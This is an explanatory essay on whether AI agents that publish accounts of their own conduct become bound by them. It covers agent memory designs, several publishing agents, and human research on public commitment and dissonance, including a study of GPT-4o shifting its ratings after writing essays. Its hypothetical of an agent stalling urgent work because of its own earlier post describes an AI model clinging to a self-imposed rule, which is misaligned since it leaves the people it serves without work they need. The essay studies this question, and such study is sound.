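# Does publishing accounts of its own conduct lock in an AI agent's later behavior?

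## How could a published statement reach an agent's later behavior?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it search the web, edit files, send messages or run code. It works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Most agents start afresh with every task, but some work for weeks or months under one name and keep written notes. A few of these publish posts about what they did, what they got wrong and what kind of agent they are. Such posts are self-narration, meaning text in which an agent describes or judges its own conduct, motives or character.

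A person who has announced a principle in public may feel bound by it. If publishing affected an agent in the same way, a public promise of caution would be an easy safeguard, but the agent might also keep acting on a mistaken self-description. People usually remember making such statements, but an agent has no trace of its own post unless stored text or a change in the model carries it forward.

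### What carries over between sessions

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and on its context, all the text the model reads before it produces that output. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. In *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, Dobson (2026) describes how commercial chatbot applications select summaries of earlier conversations and place them beside the current prompt, so that a system that retains nothing appears to have a lasting memory.

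A persistent agent is an AI system that works across many sessions and carries written records from one to the next. Developers often call such systems "always-on", although they are inactive most of the time, as Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains. An event such as a message or a timer starts a session, which is a transcript of messages and tool calls. The agent does its work, saves information about what happened and becomes inactive again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, likewise defines these systems by what they retain, not by whether they run every second.

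Agent designs differ in how much of the past the agent can see at once. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) presents an open-source agent program that runs continuously, generating thoughts without outside input and adding messages from people to the stream as observations. Other designs keep a slowly fading record of everything that has happened to the agent. In *One unbroken Claude, or a thousand glued together?*, datawitch (2026) reports that this record takes up about half the context of one such type of agent.

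Most persistent agents also need storage outside the context. A memory store holds saved notes, and text from a note enters a later context only if the agent's search finds it. An identity file describes the agent's values, manner and limits, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory store made of files that several agents can share, with a log showing which agent and session produced each memory. A store can also change between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and the memory store, extracts patterns and curates the contents. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that choosing what to keep is difficult because the agent has to decide before it knows what comes next.

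Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the whole cycle into two equations. Leaving out the terms for goals and rewards, they are:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's message or the result of a web search. The function *R* retrieves whatever is relevant to the input from the memory *M*, and the model, with weights θ, produces an action *a*. The function *U* then updates the memory based on the action and its observed result *o*. Du counts the current context as the short-term part of memory. The equations form a loop, because the agent's decisions determine what it records, and those records shape its next decisions. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute the memory for many steps.

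A past post can affect an agent's action only through the input, the memory or the weights, because the first equation has no separate term for what the agent has published.

Stored records can change what agents do. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an actively managed memory with a long context alone. However, the tasks depended on facts from earlier sessions, so the result doesn't measure how a sentence about the agent's own character would affect its behavior.

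### Four agents that publish

Anthropic retired its language model Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. In an interview about its retirement, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", and the company gave it a weekly newsletter, Claude's Corner. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that staff review each essay and post it by hand, without editing and with a high bar for vetoing anything. Staff also decide whether the model sees its earlier essays. They listed including past entries in the context as one of several arrangements to try, along with very minimal prompting. Opus 3 therefore fits the definition of a persistent agent only when someone supplies those entries. Text in the context affects the model's next output whether or not the model experiences anything. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop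 humanizing its AI models* objects that this kind of newsletter encourages vulnerable readers to attribute consciousness to chatbots, which is a separate issue from whether the essays influence the model.

Wick is the public notebook of an agent that runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and had woken 111 times by October 22, 2026. The agent publishes long posts and short notes about how it works, and the notebook's introduction mentions no human reviewer. In one entry, the agent says it wakes from notes that it wrote itself, so a question can last for days, but "the days are held in the notes, not in me". Those notes do not necessarily include the published posts. The same entry also gives a reason to be cautious about the agent's descriptions of itself. It had meant to read a chapter of about 58,000 characters slowly, but when it checked the clock, about a minute had passed since it woke.

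Envoy9 is an agent with a blog, a Bluesky account and a profile on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *My Life as Envoy9* (Envoy9, 2026) describes a GitHub repository that holds the agent's working instructions, past writing, conversation notes and records of finished and unfinished actions. Envoy9 reads the relevant guidance and recent records at the start of each session. A working guide, in effect an identity file, sets out its voice and standards, which Envoy9 says keeps it recognizable "without requiring every opinion to stay fixed". It names no outside reviewer. Envoy9 has reversed itself after publishing at least once. According to *The choice behind the sentence* (Envoy9, 2026), it published an essay about a scientific instrument one morning and withdrew it from the public pages the same day because the piece, though accurate, showed little of its own judgment. A record of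 the change remained.

Foma, the agent behind the site bokonon.ai, published technical notes and articles for about five months. In a typical one, Foma (2026) comments on another writer's post about letting agents repair failing software, and ends with a remark on Foma's own conduct: "I did not rerun anything." In *Closing this account*, Foma (2026) announced on December 1 that its operator was ending the experiment. *Closing this account* does not say whether anyone reviewed the posts before publication or whether Foma reread them, but it does mention that readers corrected Foma more than once. The posts remain online, and the agent still works out of public view.

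Outsiders know about these arrangements mostly from the agents themselves or from the company that runs one of them. An agent's description of how it uses its records is another account of its own conduct, and is weaker evidence than a log of what the program loaded.

### Four routes from a post to a later act

Suppose an agent manages a small firm's shared files. On Monday it asks the office manager before clearing out a folder, then posts on its blog, "I always ask before deleting files." On Thursday a colleague tells it to free up disk space. The post could affect what the agent does next if it is still in the agent's context, if the agent retrieves it from memory, if a reader or a web search shows it to the agent, or if it has become part of the model's training data.

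The simplest way is for the statement to remain in the agent's context. If Thursday's request arrives in the session in which the agent wrote the post, the model processes its earlier sentence along with the request, and nobody has to store or retrieve anything. The sentence leaves the context when the session ends, or sooner if the program compresses the transcript. A long context also weakens the sentence's influence, since models recall material in the middle less reliably than material near either end, as Du notes. In an agent like Headlong's, which has no session boundaries, the sentence might stay in context longer, though every context has a limit.

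If Thursday opens a new session, the agent has to load the sentence from storage. If the agent or its operator copied it into the identity file, the agent reads it at the start of every session. If the agent only saved the post among its notes, a search prompted by "free up disk space" has to find it, and Du observes that the immediate request is often a poor search query. Repeated summarizing can also gradually remove a sentence. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and keeps a rolling summary. After a week, its 350 turns have been through at least three rounds of compression, and an instruction from the first day, "never call the production database directly", is the kind of rare but important detail that tends to vanish by the third. The example is hypothetical, although Du says it mirrors reported problems in deployed chatbots and coding assistants. A rule about asking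 before deletions could be lost in the same way.

An agent would retrieve a published statement in the same way as a private note with the same wording, unless the stored record also includes the fact that other people have seen the statement. Envoy9 makes the related point that a promise to improve is worth little until someone writes the change into the files that later sessions will use.

Readers and web searches differ from the other routes because the statement usually has to be public. The colleague who asks for disk space may have seen the blog and add, "You always check with us first, right?" Or the agent may look up advice on file deletion and find its own post. Published text does reach agents this way, including agents that did not write it. Wick read one of Opus 3's essays on the web and compared its own way of working with what the older model had written about patience. Readers'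 reactions to a post may also affect the agent. An office manager reassured by the sentence might give the agent wider permission to delete files, which would change the agent's situation even if it never saw the sentence again. Some agents filter what reaches them this way. Envoy9 lets other agents' arguments change its opinions but does not take instructions from them.

Training is the slowest route. Companies that build language models gather much of their training text from the public web, and each post they collect contributes, along with an enormous amount of other writing, to the weights of a later model. This cannot help on Thursday, but it could matter a year later if the firm moves its agent to a newer model. It could equally affect agents that have no connection with the firm. Finding out how large such effects are requires experiments on training text. Posts can be collected even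 after their author becomes inactive. Foma has stopped posting, for example, but anyone collecting web text can still copy its articles.

So if an agent never encounters a post again, either directly or through what readers do in response, the post can affect the agent only through training. An agent could publish every day for a year and, if its sessions load none of those posts, be no more constrained on the last day than on the first.

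### What would count as lock-in

If the agent does ask before deleting anything on Thursday, that alone shows very little. Consistency pressure is any influence that makes a later statement or action agree with an earlier one because the agent made the earlier one. Lock-in is a stronger effect, in which an earlier statement keeps changing later choices even after evidence or circumstances favor a different choice.

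The invented firm's circumstances then change. It now backs up every file each hour, the office manager is away for two weeks, and a full disk is about to stop the invoices going out. Asking first would hold up the invoices and protect almost nothing. If the agent still waits for an answer, and would not have waited had it never posted the sentence, that is lock-in. Calling it lock-in means judging that the circumstances favor not waiting, and people can disagree about that. An owner who distrusts backups might call the same behavior reliable.

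Much of what looks like lock-in is a stable disposition that produces both the statement and the later behavior. If training has made a model careful with irreversible steps, it will ask before deleting files, and it will say that it asks when it writes about itself. The post then describes the habit but doesn't maintain it. An experimenter can check this by giving the same model the same request with and without the post in its context. If the model asks equally often in both cases, the post made no difference.

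An agent that is obeying its operator can look the same from outside as one locked in by its own post. The operator may have put a line in the identity file telling the agent to keep to whatever it has published. The post then determines what the agent does, but the agent follows it because the operator said to. To distinguish this from lock-in, one would delete the instruction, leave the post in place, and see whether the agent still follows the post.

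Ordinary learning from a true record is the hardest route to separate out. Suppose the agent's notes for Monday record that the folder contained the only copy of a signed lease, and that the manager noticed this because the agent asked. An agent that reads the note on Thursday has a good reason to ask again. The note is evidence about the firm's files, and would be equally good evidence if a colleague had written it. Envoy9 describes this kind of use when it says a saved note about being too agreeable can help it speak more directly next time. An agent learning this way should stop asking once it knows the folder is backed up hourly.

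A useful record can still cause lock-in even if its wording never changes. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence simply because it "retrieves more strongly". The note about the lease might keep ranking above the newer note about backups in every search about deletions, so the agent would go on asking.

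## Are people bound by what they say about themselves in public?

The idea that a published statement binds its author comes from research on people. Social psychologists use the term "public commitment" for a statement of position or intention that the speaker knows others can see. Since the 1950s they have tested whether making one leads people to stick to a judgment, grant a further request, see themselves differently, or do what they pledged. The results vary widely. Writing down a judgment can protect a person from most group pressure, while pledges to save energy have mostly had no measurable effect on energy use.

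### Holding to a judgment under pressure

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), asked 101 students at New York University which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but each student also learned what other participants had supposedly answered, and on 12 of every 18 trials the others unanimously chose a line that was clearly wrong. For some students, the others were actors in the same room. The rest sat behind partitions and saw the answers as lights on a panel that an assistant controlled. Each student judged one series of 18 with the lines in view and another from memory, which gave them 24 opportunities to follow the group into an error.

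Some students wrote down their own judgment before they learned the group's. In one version they wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial, knowing nobody else would see it. In another they wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away. In the public version they signed the sheet and handed it to the experimenter. The averages below count only errors in the group's direction.

| What the student wrote beforehand | Errors behind partitions | Errors face to face |
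|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Judgment on an erasable pad | 3.90 | – |
| Judgment on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Judgment on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Behind the partitions, the pad cut errors by about a third and the signed sheet by about three quarters. But the unsigned sheet worked just as well as the signed one, and in the face-to-face groups the students who signed made slightly more errors than those who didn't. Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that other people's expectations would add to a person's own wish to be consistent. They suspected that writing in ink felt public even when nobody would collect the sheet, but they didn't test this directly. Reminding can't explain the difference between pad and paper, because students in both versions could still read their own judgment when they answered, though only the paper record outlasted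 the trial. Each group had 11 to 13 students, so small differences between the conditions mean little.

The experiment measured consistency over a few minutes, and the students' first judgments were nearly always right. Deutsch and Gerard acknowledge that the group's unanimous answer was some evidence against those judgments, but nothing about the lines gave the students a reason to change their answers. The experiment therefore showed that the students resisted group pressure, not that they were locked in to their first answers.

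Giving in during the first series also carried over to the second. Students who began with the harder series, judging the lines from memory, averaged 5.71 errors across the two series, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard thought that giving in once made it easier to give in again.

An audience can also pull a person away from an earlier view. Students who had written nothing down made more errors when they sat face to face than when they sat behind partitions. When the experimenters offered theater tickets to the most accurate groups, students behind partitions made 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as without the prize. Seven of the 15 students in that condition said they felt obligated to the others.

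### From a small favor to a large one

People may also act consistently with something they have done, even if they never announced a principle. For *Compliance Without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the household products. Of the women who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

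Another group agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller never asked them. Of these women, 33% accepted the large request, which is not reliably different from 22% with 36 women in each condition. Agreeing to answer had much less effect than agreeing and then answering.

In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request had been to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, so the effect spread beyond the original topic. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people had begun to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things, which is close to what psychologists call self-perception.

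Later evidence is weaker. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) combined the results of the later experiments and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or one in the opposite direction.

### Describing oneself to an audience

An agent's post about its own character is more like a self-description than a judgment about lines. In Tice's *Self-Concept Change and Self-Presentation* (1992), whose procedure later researchers copied, students answered questions about their lives while playing an introvert or an extravert. In the public version, they gave their names and hometowns and knew that a graduate student could hear them. In the private version, they were anonymous and nobody listened. Students who had played the role in public then rated their true personality as closer to it than those who had played it in private. In one experiment,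 students who had publicly played an extravert also sat closer to a stranger in a waiting room than those who had publicly played an introvert.

Gonzales and Hancock moved this procedure online in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (2008). They asked 76 students to play an introvert or an extravert while answering four questions about friends, family, activities and college, using real examples from their lives. Half wrote in a text document that a single graduate student would analyze later. The others posted their answers to a blog, beginning with their name, age, major, hometown and dormitory. Everyone then rated their actual personality on a scale from 10 (very introverted) to 110 (very extraverted).

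On the blog, students who had played introverts scored 63 and those who had played extraverts scored 77. In the private document, the introvert group scored 81 and the extravert group scored 71, but this difference was not statistically significant. Gonzales and Hancock concluded that only public self-presentation had changed how people saw themselves, and they called this change "identity shift".

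Part of the contrast between blog and document, however, comes from the unexplained reversal among the private writers. When Gonzales and Hancock analyzed the roles separately, posting publicly made a difference only for the students who had played introverts. They also took no personality ratings beforehand, so they could compare groups but not measure whether any student changed. The students rated themselves within minutes of posting, the experimenters deleted the posts at once, and nobody measured the students' later behavior.

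Gonzales and Hancock also pointed out a flaw in their design. The public writers had an audience and had given their names, so either could have caused the effect. *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Liang and colleagues, 2011) removed the names. Its 212 students played an introvert or an extravert, either on a public blog or in a form that went to what looked like a personality-analysis program. Half of each group then received a short message confirming the trait they had played. On the blog it came from a supposed graduate student, and in the private version it came from the program.

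When the students were not named, the audience mattered little. They rated the blog as more public than the private form, 5.6 against 4.0 out of 7, but the effect of publicness on their self-ratings was small and narrowly missed statistical significance. Its correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for feedback. Walther and colleagues concluded that role, audience and feedback had worked together, but their averages suggest that the audience had a smaller effect than this implies. Among students who received no feedback, those who had played extraverts rated themselves more extraverted than those who had played introverts, by only 0.12 points on the blog and 0.64 in private on an 11-point scale. The public difference in Gonzales and Hancock's experiment was 1.34 points on the same scale. With feedback, the gap in Walther and colleagues' experiment grew to 0.95 points on the blog and 1.20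 in private.

So the confirming message had a larger effect than the audience, and it worked even when it came from a program whose "analysis" was a fixed text. If AI agents that publish accounts of their conduct resembled these students, readers' replies would affect them more than posting itself. This is only an inference, because all the writers in these experiments were people.

Other findings suggest that an audience matters more when it can identify the speaker. Gonzales and Hancock describe an experiment by Kelly and Rodriguez in which each participant recorded two videos, one introverted and one extraverted, and learned that others would see only one of them. Participants' views of themselves moved toward the video that others would see. Because everyone had played both roles, acting alone can't explain the shift. In another experiment, people who had publicly presented themselves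 as Starbucks fans on a chat platform identified with the brand more than those who had done so privately. *Self-effects and public commitment on social media* (Lew and Flanagin, 2024) cites that experiment as part of the evidence that identity shift requires the speaker to be identifiable.

Dolan (2020), in *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments*, reports research by Jorge Peña and colleagues suggesting that a virtual reality experience may not be enough to produce the effect. It is also uncertain whether a change in self-image changes behavior. According to *Think Twice before You Post*, a study of online self-presentation, changes in self-concept affect behavior only in particular domains, and the results depend heavily on who takes part.

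### Pledges outside the laboratory

A pledge names something the speaker will do, so researchers can check whether the speaker did it. *Patient Commitment to Health (PACT-Health) in the Heart Failure Population* (Meeker, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) lists studies in which public commitments increased recycling, towel reuse in hotels, donations and voting, and helped dieters lose weight. Meeker and colleagues cite these positive results to justify a new program for heart patients, so the list doesn't show how often pledges fail.

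Reviews that pool many studies give a better idea of whether commitments change behavior. Lokhorst and colleagues (2013) combined experiments on environmental behavior and found that commitments had a positive effect on average. Several of those experiments paired the commitment with another treatment, such as information or feedback, so the effect of the commitment alone is hard to isolate. Vesely, Klöckner and colleagues (2022), in *Norms, prices, and commitment*, screened more than 31,000 records for field experiments on energy use and concluded that the effects of commitment were "essentially zero for the most part".

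The two reviews don't necessarily conflict. Hanging up a towel is a single act, and a person can remember the pledge while doing it. A household's electricity use is the sum of hundreds of small habits, often shared among several people, and perhaps only one of them made the pledge. Vesely and colleagues also warn that small samples have made much of earlier social science unreliable, and that an average near zero can hide a strong response in one part of the population.

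An older study found that publicity helped even with energy use. In *Commitment and Voluntary Energy Conservation* (1976), Pallak and Cummings asked Iowa homeowners to try to save gas. Those who agreed to let the researchers publish their names increased their gas use less over the following weeks than those promised anonymity. This is one of the few field experiments to compare a public commitment with a private one. Most other field experiments compare a pledge with no pledge, so they can't show whether the audience mattered.

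*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) describes a 2014 trial with eleven physicians and three nurse practitioners at five community clinics in Los Angeles. Those in the treatment group signed a poster-sized letter about avoiding unnecessary antibiotics, which then hung in their examination rooms. Over 12 weeks, their rate of inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections fell from about 43% to 34%, while the comparison group's rate rose from about 44% to 53%. After adjusting for the starting rates, the trial's researchers estimated the difference at about 20 percentage points.

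The effect is large for a single poster, but about half of it comes from the unexplained rise in the comparison group, and the trial had very few clinicians (14). The poster also had two advantages over a promise made once and filed away. Patients could read it while they waited, and some may have stopped asking for antibiotics or accepted a refusal more easily. It also stayed on the wall throughout the trial, so it reminded the clinicians of their promise when they were deciding whether to prescribe.

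Supporting a cause online can take almost no effort, and often leads to no further action. Chou, Hsu and Hernon (2020), in *From slacktivism to activism*, cite a campaign with the charity Heifer International that drew likes or shares from almost 6.4 million people, of whom 30 donated.

### When being noticed reduces effort

Publicity can even make people less likely to act on their intentions. In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009) studied students who wanted to become psychologists or lawyers. The students wrote down things they intended to do toward that goal, such as reading law journals regularly. The experimenter read and acknowledged some students' intentions but not others'. In three experiments, students whose intentions were acknowledged did less to carry them out. In one, law students in this group spent less time working on legal cases when given the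 chance. The effect appeared only among students who were strongly committed to the profession.

The fourth experiment suggested an explanation. Law students felt more as if they were already lawyers after someone had noticed their intention. Students study law journals partly to become lawyers and to look like them. If recognition already gives them some of that, they have less reason to do the reading.

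This helps explain why the result differs from the more encouraging ones. The doctors' poster concerned a specific kind of decision, which they made repeatedly in front of people who had read the promise. Someone who announces an intention to become a certain kind of person, by contrast, can earn approval before doing anything. An agent's statement that "I always ask before deleting files" could work either way, depending on whether readers treat it as a rule they can check or as proof of good character.

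Behaving well can also make people feel freer to behave badly afterward, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some students the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements. Those students were later more willing than others to say that a man would suit a stereotypically male job better. They had in effect described themselves as unprejudiced, and then acted less consistently with that description. In a further experiment, the effect appeared even when the audience for the later statement did not know about the earlier one, so people were not simply relying on a good reputation.

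*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found that people tend to behave less morally after doing or recalling something good. The average difference was 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small, and the true effect may be even smaller because published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who expects a virtuous self-description to produce virtuous behavior automatically.

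### What strengthens or weakens the effect

People seem more likely to absorb a self-description that they chose to give. Tice found the largest changes when participants felt free to refuse the role, drew on their own past and expected to meet the audience again. Gonzales and Hancock likewise let students withdraw if they didn't want to play the assigned trait, and two did. But people don't always act on a pledge they freely make. Chou and colleagues gave 93 students the option of signing a pledge to support behavioral research, and all of them signed. When the students then had a chance to help by suggesting ways to recruit participants for studies, more than half suggested nothing.

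Students who wrote their signature with the cursor offered 1.82 suggestions on average, compared with 0.96 for those who typed their initials and 0.77 for those who clicked a Like button. Chou and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes the variance of the counts equals their average, but the variance among students who signed with the cursor was almost three times the average, so these differences are less certain than they look. The experiment also had no group that went without a pledge, so it can't show that signing increased help at all.

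Effort probably matters more when it goes into the promised kind of act. In Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, women who had answered the soap questions were far more likely to comply with a later request than women who had only agreed to answer them. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the later experiments and likewise found that a first request increases later compliance more when people carry it out, and when someone then tells them that they are helpful. Being told this resembles the confirming feedback in the experiment by Walther and colleagues.

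The size of an audience seems to matter less than who is in it. In two studies of people sharing personal experiences on social media, Lew and Flanagin found that posting publicly did not directly make people more committed to what they had posted. People felt more committed, and reported more vivid memories of the experience, when they believed that those close to them knew about the post. These findings are based on self-reports, not observations of later conduct. Meeker and colleagues interviewed only seven heart patients, who thought their peers would motivate them better than their families would.

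Chou and colleagues used the same idea to improve online pledges. The 301 people they surveyed blamed the failure of such pledges mainly on a lack of accountability and guilt. The researchers then asked people to pledge with both their own name and the name of someone important to them. In a three-month field experiment, people who pledged this way followed through more than those who clicked Like or typed only their own name. Laboratory experiments suggested that the extra effort of writing a second name was not the reason.

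A specific promise gives people less room to decide they have already kept it. Baca-Motes and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment and Behavior Change: Evidence from the Field*, asked hotel guests at check-in to commit to reusing their towels. Guests who made a specific commitment and received a lapel pin symbolizing it were over 25% more likely to hang up a towel for reuse. Because the pin also reminded guests of their commitment and showed it to others, the effect is hard to attribute to the words alone.

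How hard a statement is to take back is central to the theory but has been tested less directly. The psychologist Barry Schlenker, whom Lew and Flanagin quote, argued that public behavior commits people partly because it is "more difficult to revoke". If so, posts that disappear after a day should bind the people who write them less than permanent posts do. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment fits this view, since writing on an erasable pad protected students from group pressure less than writing on paper did. Yet most pledges are easy to break, because nobody imposes a penalty and few people check. The main deterrent is embarrassment in front of people whose opinion the speaker values, and it is weaker for someone who can openly explain a change of mind. Envoy9's same-day withdrawal of its essay was about as easy as a public reversal can be.

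## Does writing a statement change its author's attitude?

The students who judged lines for Deutsch and Gerard wrote down what they already believed. In other experiments, researchers ask people to write or say something they don't believe, and afterward people tend to agree with it a little more. If posting had the same effect on an AI agent, an exaggerated self-description could gradually become the agent's real position. Psychologists have several explanations for the change in people, and the explanations differ on which statements should cause it.

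### Four explanations

In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs or acts conflict, and that they try to reduce it. Someone who has praised a thing they dislike can't take back the words, so they can reduce the discomfort by deciding that they like it. Their attitude should change most when the act clearly contradicts it and no outside reason, such as an order or a large payment, explains the act.

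Elliot Aronson narrowed cognitive dissonance theory in 1969. In his self-consistency theory, an act causes discomfort when it threatens a firm expectation about oneself, especially the belief that one is decent and competent. A salesman who thinks exaggeration is part of the job could praise a bad product without changing his mind about it, while someone who values honesty would need to justify saying the same thing.

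Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains attitude change without discomfort. Bem proposed that people infer their own attitudes from what they have done, as an observer would. Someone who notices that they have taken the stairs every day this month may conclude that they like exercise. Observers also consider the circumstances, so they give little weight to praise that someone was paid to give. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which examines how people's avatars influence their behavior, describes a later compromise between self-perception and dissonance theory, in which self-perception better describes people whose attitudes are vague and dissonance better describes people whose actions plainly contradict a belief.

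In 1971 James Tedeschi, Barry Schlenker and Thomas Bonoma suggested that a writer's attitude may not change. Their account, known as impression management, is that people want to look consistent to others, so they report an opinion that matches what others have seen them do. If so, the reported change should shrink when nobody can compare what people report with what they did.

### Why one dollar worked better than twenty

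The best-known experiment in this field fits all four explanations. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants repeatedly turn pegs on a board, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. Afterward they rated the task from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives average ratings of 1.35 for those who received $1, −0.05 for those who received $20, and −0.45 for a comparison group that didn't have to lie. The $1 group was also the most willing to take part in a similar experiment.

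The $1 group rated the task more highly than the $20 group, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards simply made people feel better about a task. Festinger argued that $20 justified the lie and $1 did not, so the people paid $1 reduced the conflict between what they had said and what they thought by deciding that the task had been fairly enjoyable. Aronson's theory predicts the same order, because deceiving a stranger for $1 is harder to square with being a decent person. Bem argued that participants judged their own attitudes as a bystander would. Someone who praises a task for $1 probably liked it, while someone who does so for $20 may have wanted the money. A participant who had lied for $1 and cared about appearances could also have given the task a good rating to look more honest.

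To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary or measure something that only some of them require, such as discomfort, a threat to self-image or an audience. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper did this by giving participants a pill. Those who could blame the pill for their tension changed their attitudes less. This result suggests that discomfort matters, and it is hard to explain by self-perception alone. But the experiment had only about ten people in each condition. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred experiments of this general kind, almost all with fewer than 40 people per condition. Samples this small often produce exaggerated effects.

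### Thirty-nine laboratories repeat the experiment

In later versions of the design, which psychologists call induced compliance, participants usually write an essay against their own view. Researchers vary how free participants feel to refuse, instead of how much they earn. If people believe they chose to write the essay, they can't blame anyone else for it, so most versions of dissonance theory predict a larger attitude change.

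Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). At most sites, students had up to five minutes to type arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, and believed that a university committee would read them. The experimenter reminded some students that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form. The experimenter told others only to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to investigate. The main analysis covered 3,822 students, most of whom had also given their opinion at least a week earlier.

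| Average | For the policy, free to refuse | For the policy, told to write | Neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterward (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who had a choice felt freer than those who simply followed the instruction, but they ended up no more favorable to the policy. Students who argued for the policy supported it slightly more than those who wrote about something else, by 0.26 standard deviations. Support also rose by about half a point in this neutral group, so arguing for the policy added only another half a point, and the students remained firmly opposed to it.

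The discomfort measurements are hard to interpret. Students felt more conflicted when they argued against their own view, which fits dissonance theory, and Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception theory. But the students who felt most conflicted were the least favorable to the policy afterward, and adjusting for discomfort didn't reduce the essay's effect. Perhaps the students with the strongest objections found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade.

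The students may instead have persuaded themselves. Thinking up reasons for a policy can make it seem more reasonable, even if the writer feels no discomfort and draws no conclusion about what kind of person they are. The neutral essays contained no arguments for the policy, so the experiment can't distinguish self-persuasion from dissonance.

Critics of the replication focused on how it manipulated choice. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students who were instructed to argue for the policy still rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies had found even higher ratings in their "low-choice" groups and were still presented as support for the theory. Another team reanalyzed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their attitudes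 more after arguing for the policy. Feeling free may have caused the larger change, but people with strong opinions might both feel less free and change less. Sleegers and colleagues accept that one failed replication doesn't disprove dissonance theory. Still, the best available evidence from people gives little reason to expect choice to have a large effect.

### GPT-4o writes about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave an essay task of this kind to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. In each of 150 conversations, the model wrote an essay of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin is a good leader, arguing that he is a bad one, or explaining the normal distribution. The researchers then gave it what they described as an unrelated task, rating Putin on four seven-point scales, and told it to rely on its broad knowledge and not on the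 essay. The model rated Putin much higher after writing in his favor than after explaining the normal distribution, and much lower after writing against him.

Lehr and colleagues registered the plan for their second study, which had 900 conversations, before collecting the data. In half of the conversations, they told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose" which kind of essay to write, but that they already had a few of one kind and needed more of the other. In the rest, they ordered it to write a particular essay and added a sentence beginning "I insist". The averages below combine the four ratings and show, in standard deviations, how far each group was from the average of all the conversations.

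| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Most of the change occurred even when writers had no choice. When they were ordered to write, the favorable essay raised the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations compared with the neutral essay, and the hostile essay lowered them by 0.81. When the instructions offered a choice, the changes were 1.24 and 1.09. The choice wording therefore increased the effect of each essay by roughly a third, and both increases were statistically significant. The increase was less consistent in smaller pilot studies. In the first, for instance, choice strengthened the effect of the hostile essay but not that of the favorable one.

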